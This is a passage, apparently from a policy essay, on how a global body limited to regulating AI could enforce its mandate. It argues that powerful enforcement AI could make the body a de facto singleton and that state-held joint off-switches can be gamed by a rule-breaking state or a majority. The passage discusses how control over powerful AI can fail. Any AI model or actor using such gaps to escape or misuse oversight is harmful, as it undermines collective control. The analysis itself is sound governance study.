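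The limit is hardest to keep in enforcement. If the body relied on its members' armies, it could not overrule the strongest of them. If it had AI systems powerful enough to defeat any member, it could also use them for purposes unrelated to AI, and it would be a singleton in everything except its legal mandate. States might keep it within that mandate by holding joint off-switches, which Hendrycks and colleagues suggest for AI projects. But if any one state could switch off the systems, a state that broke the rules could do so just before it was caught. If switching them off took a majority, a majority that wanted to use them for other purposes could leave them on.
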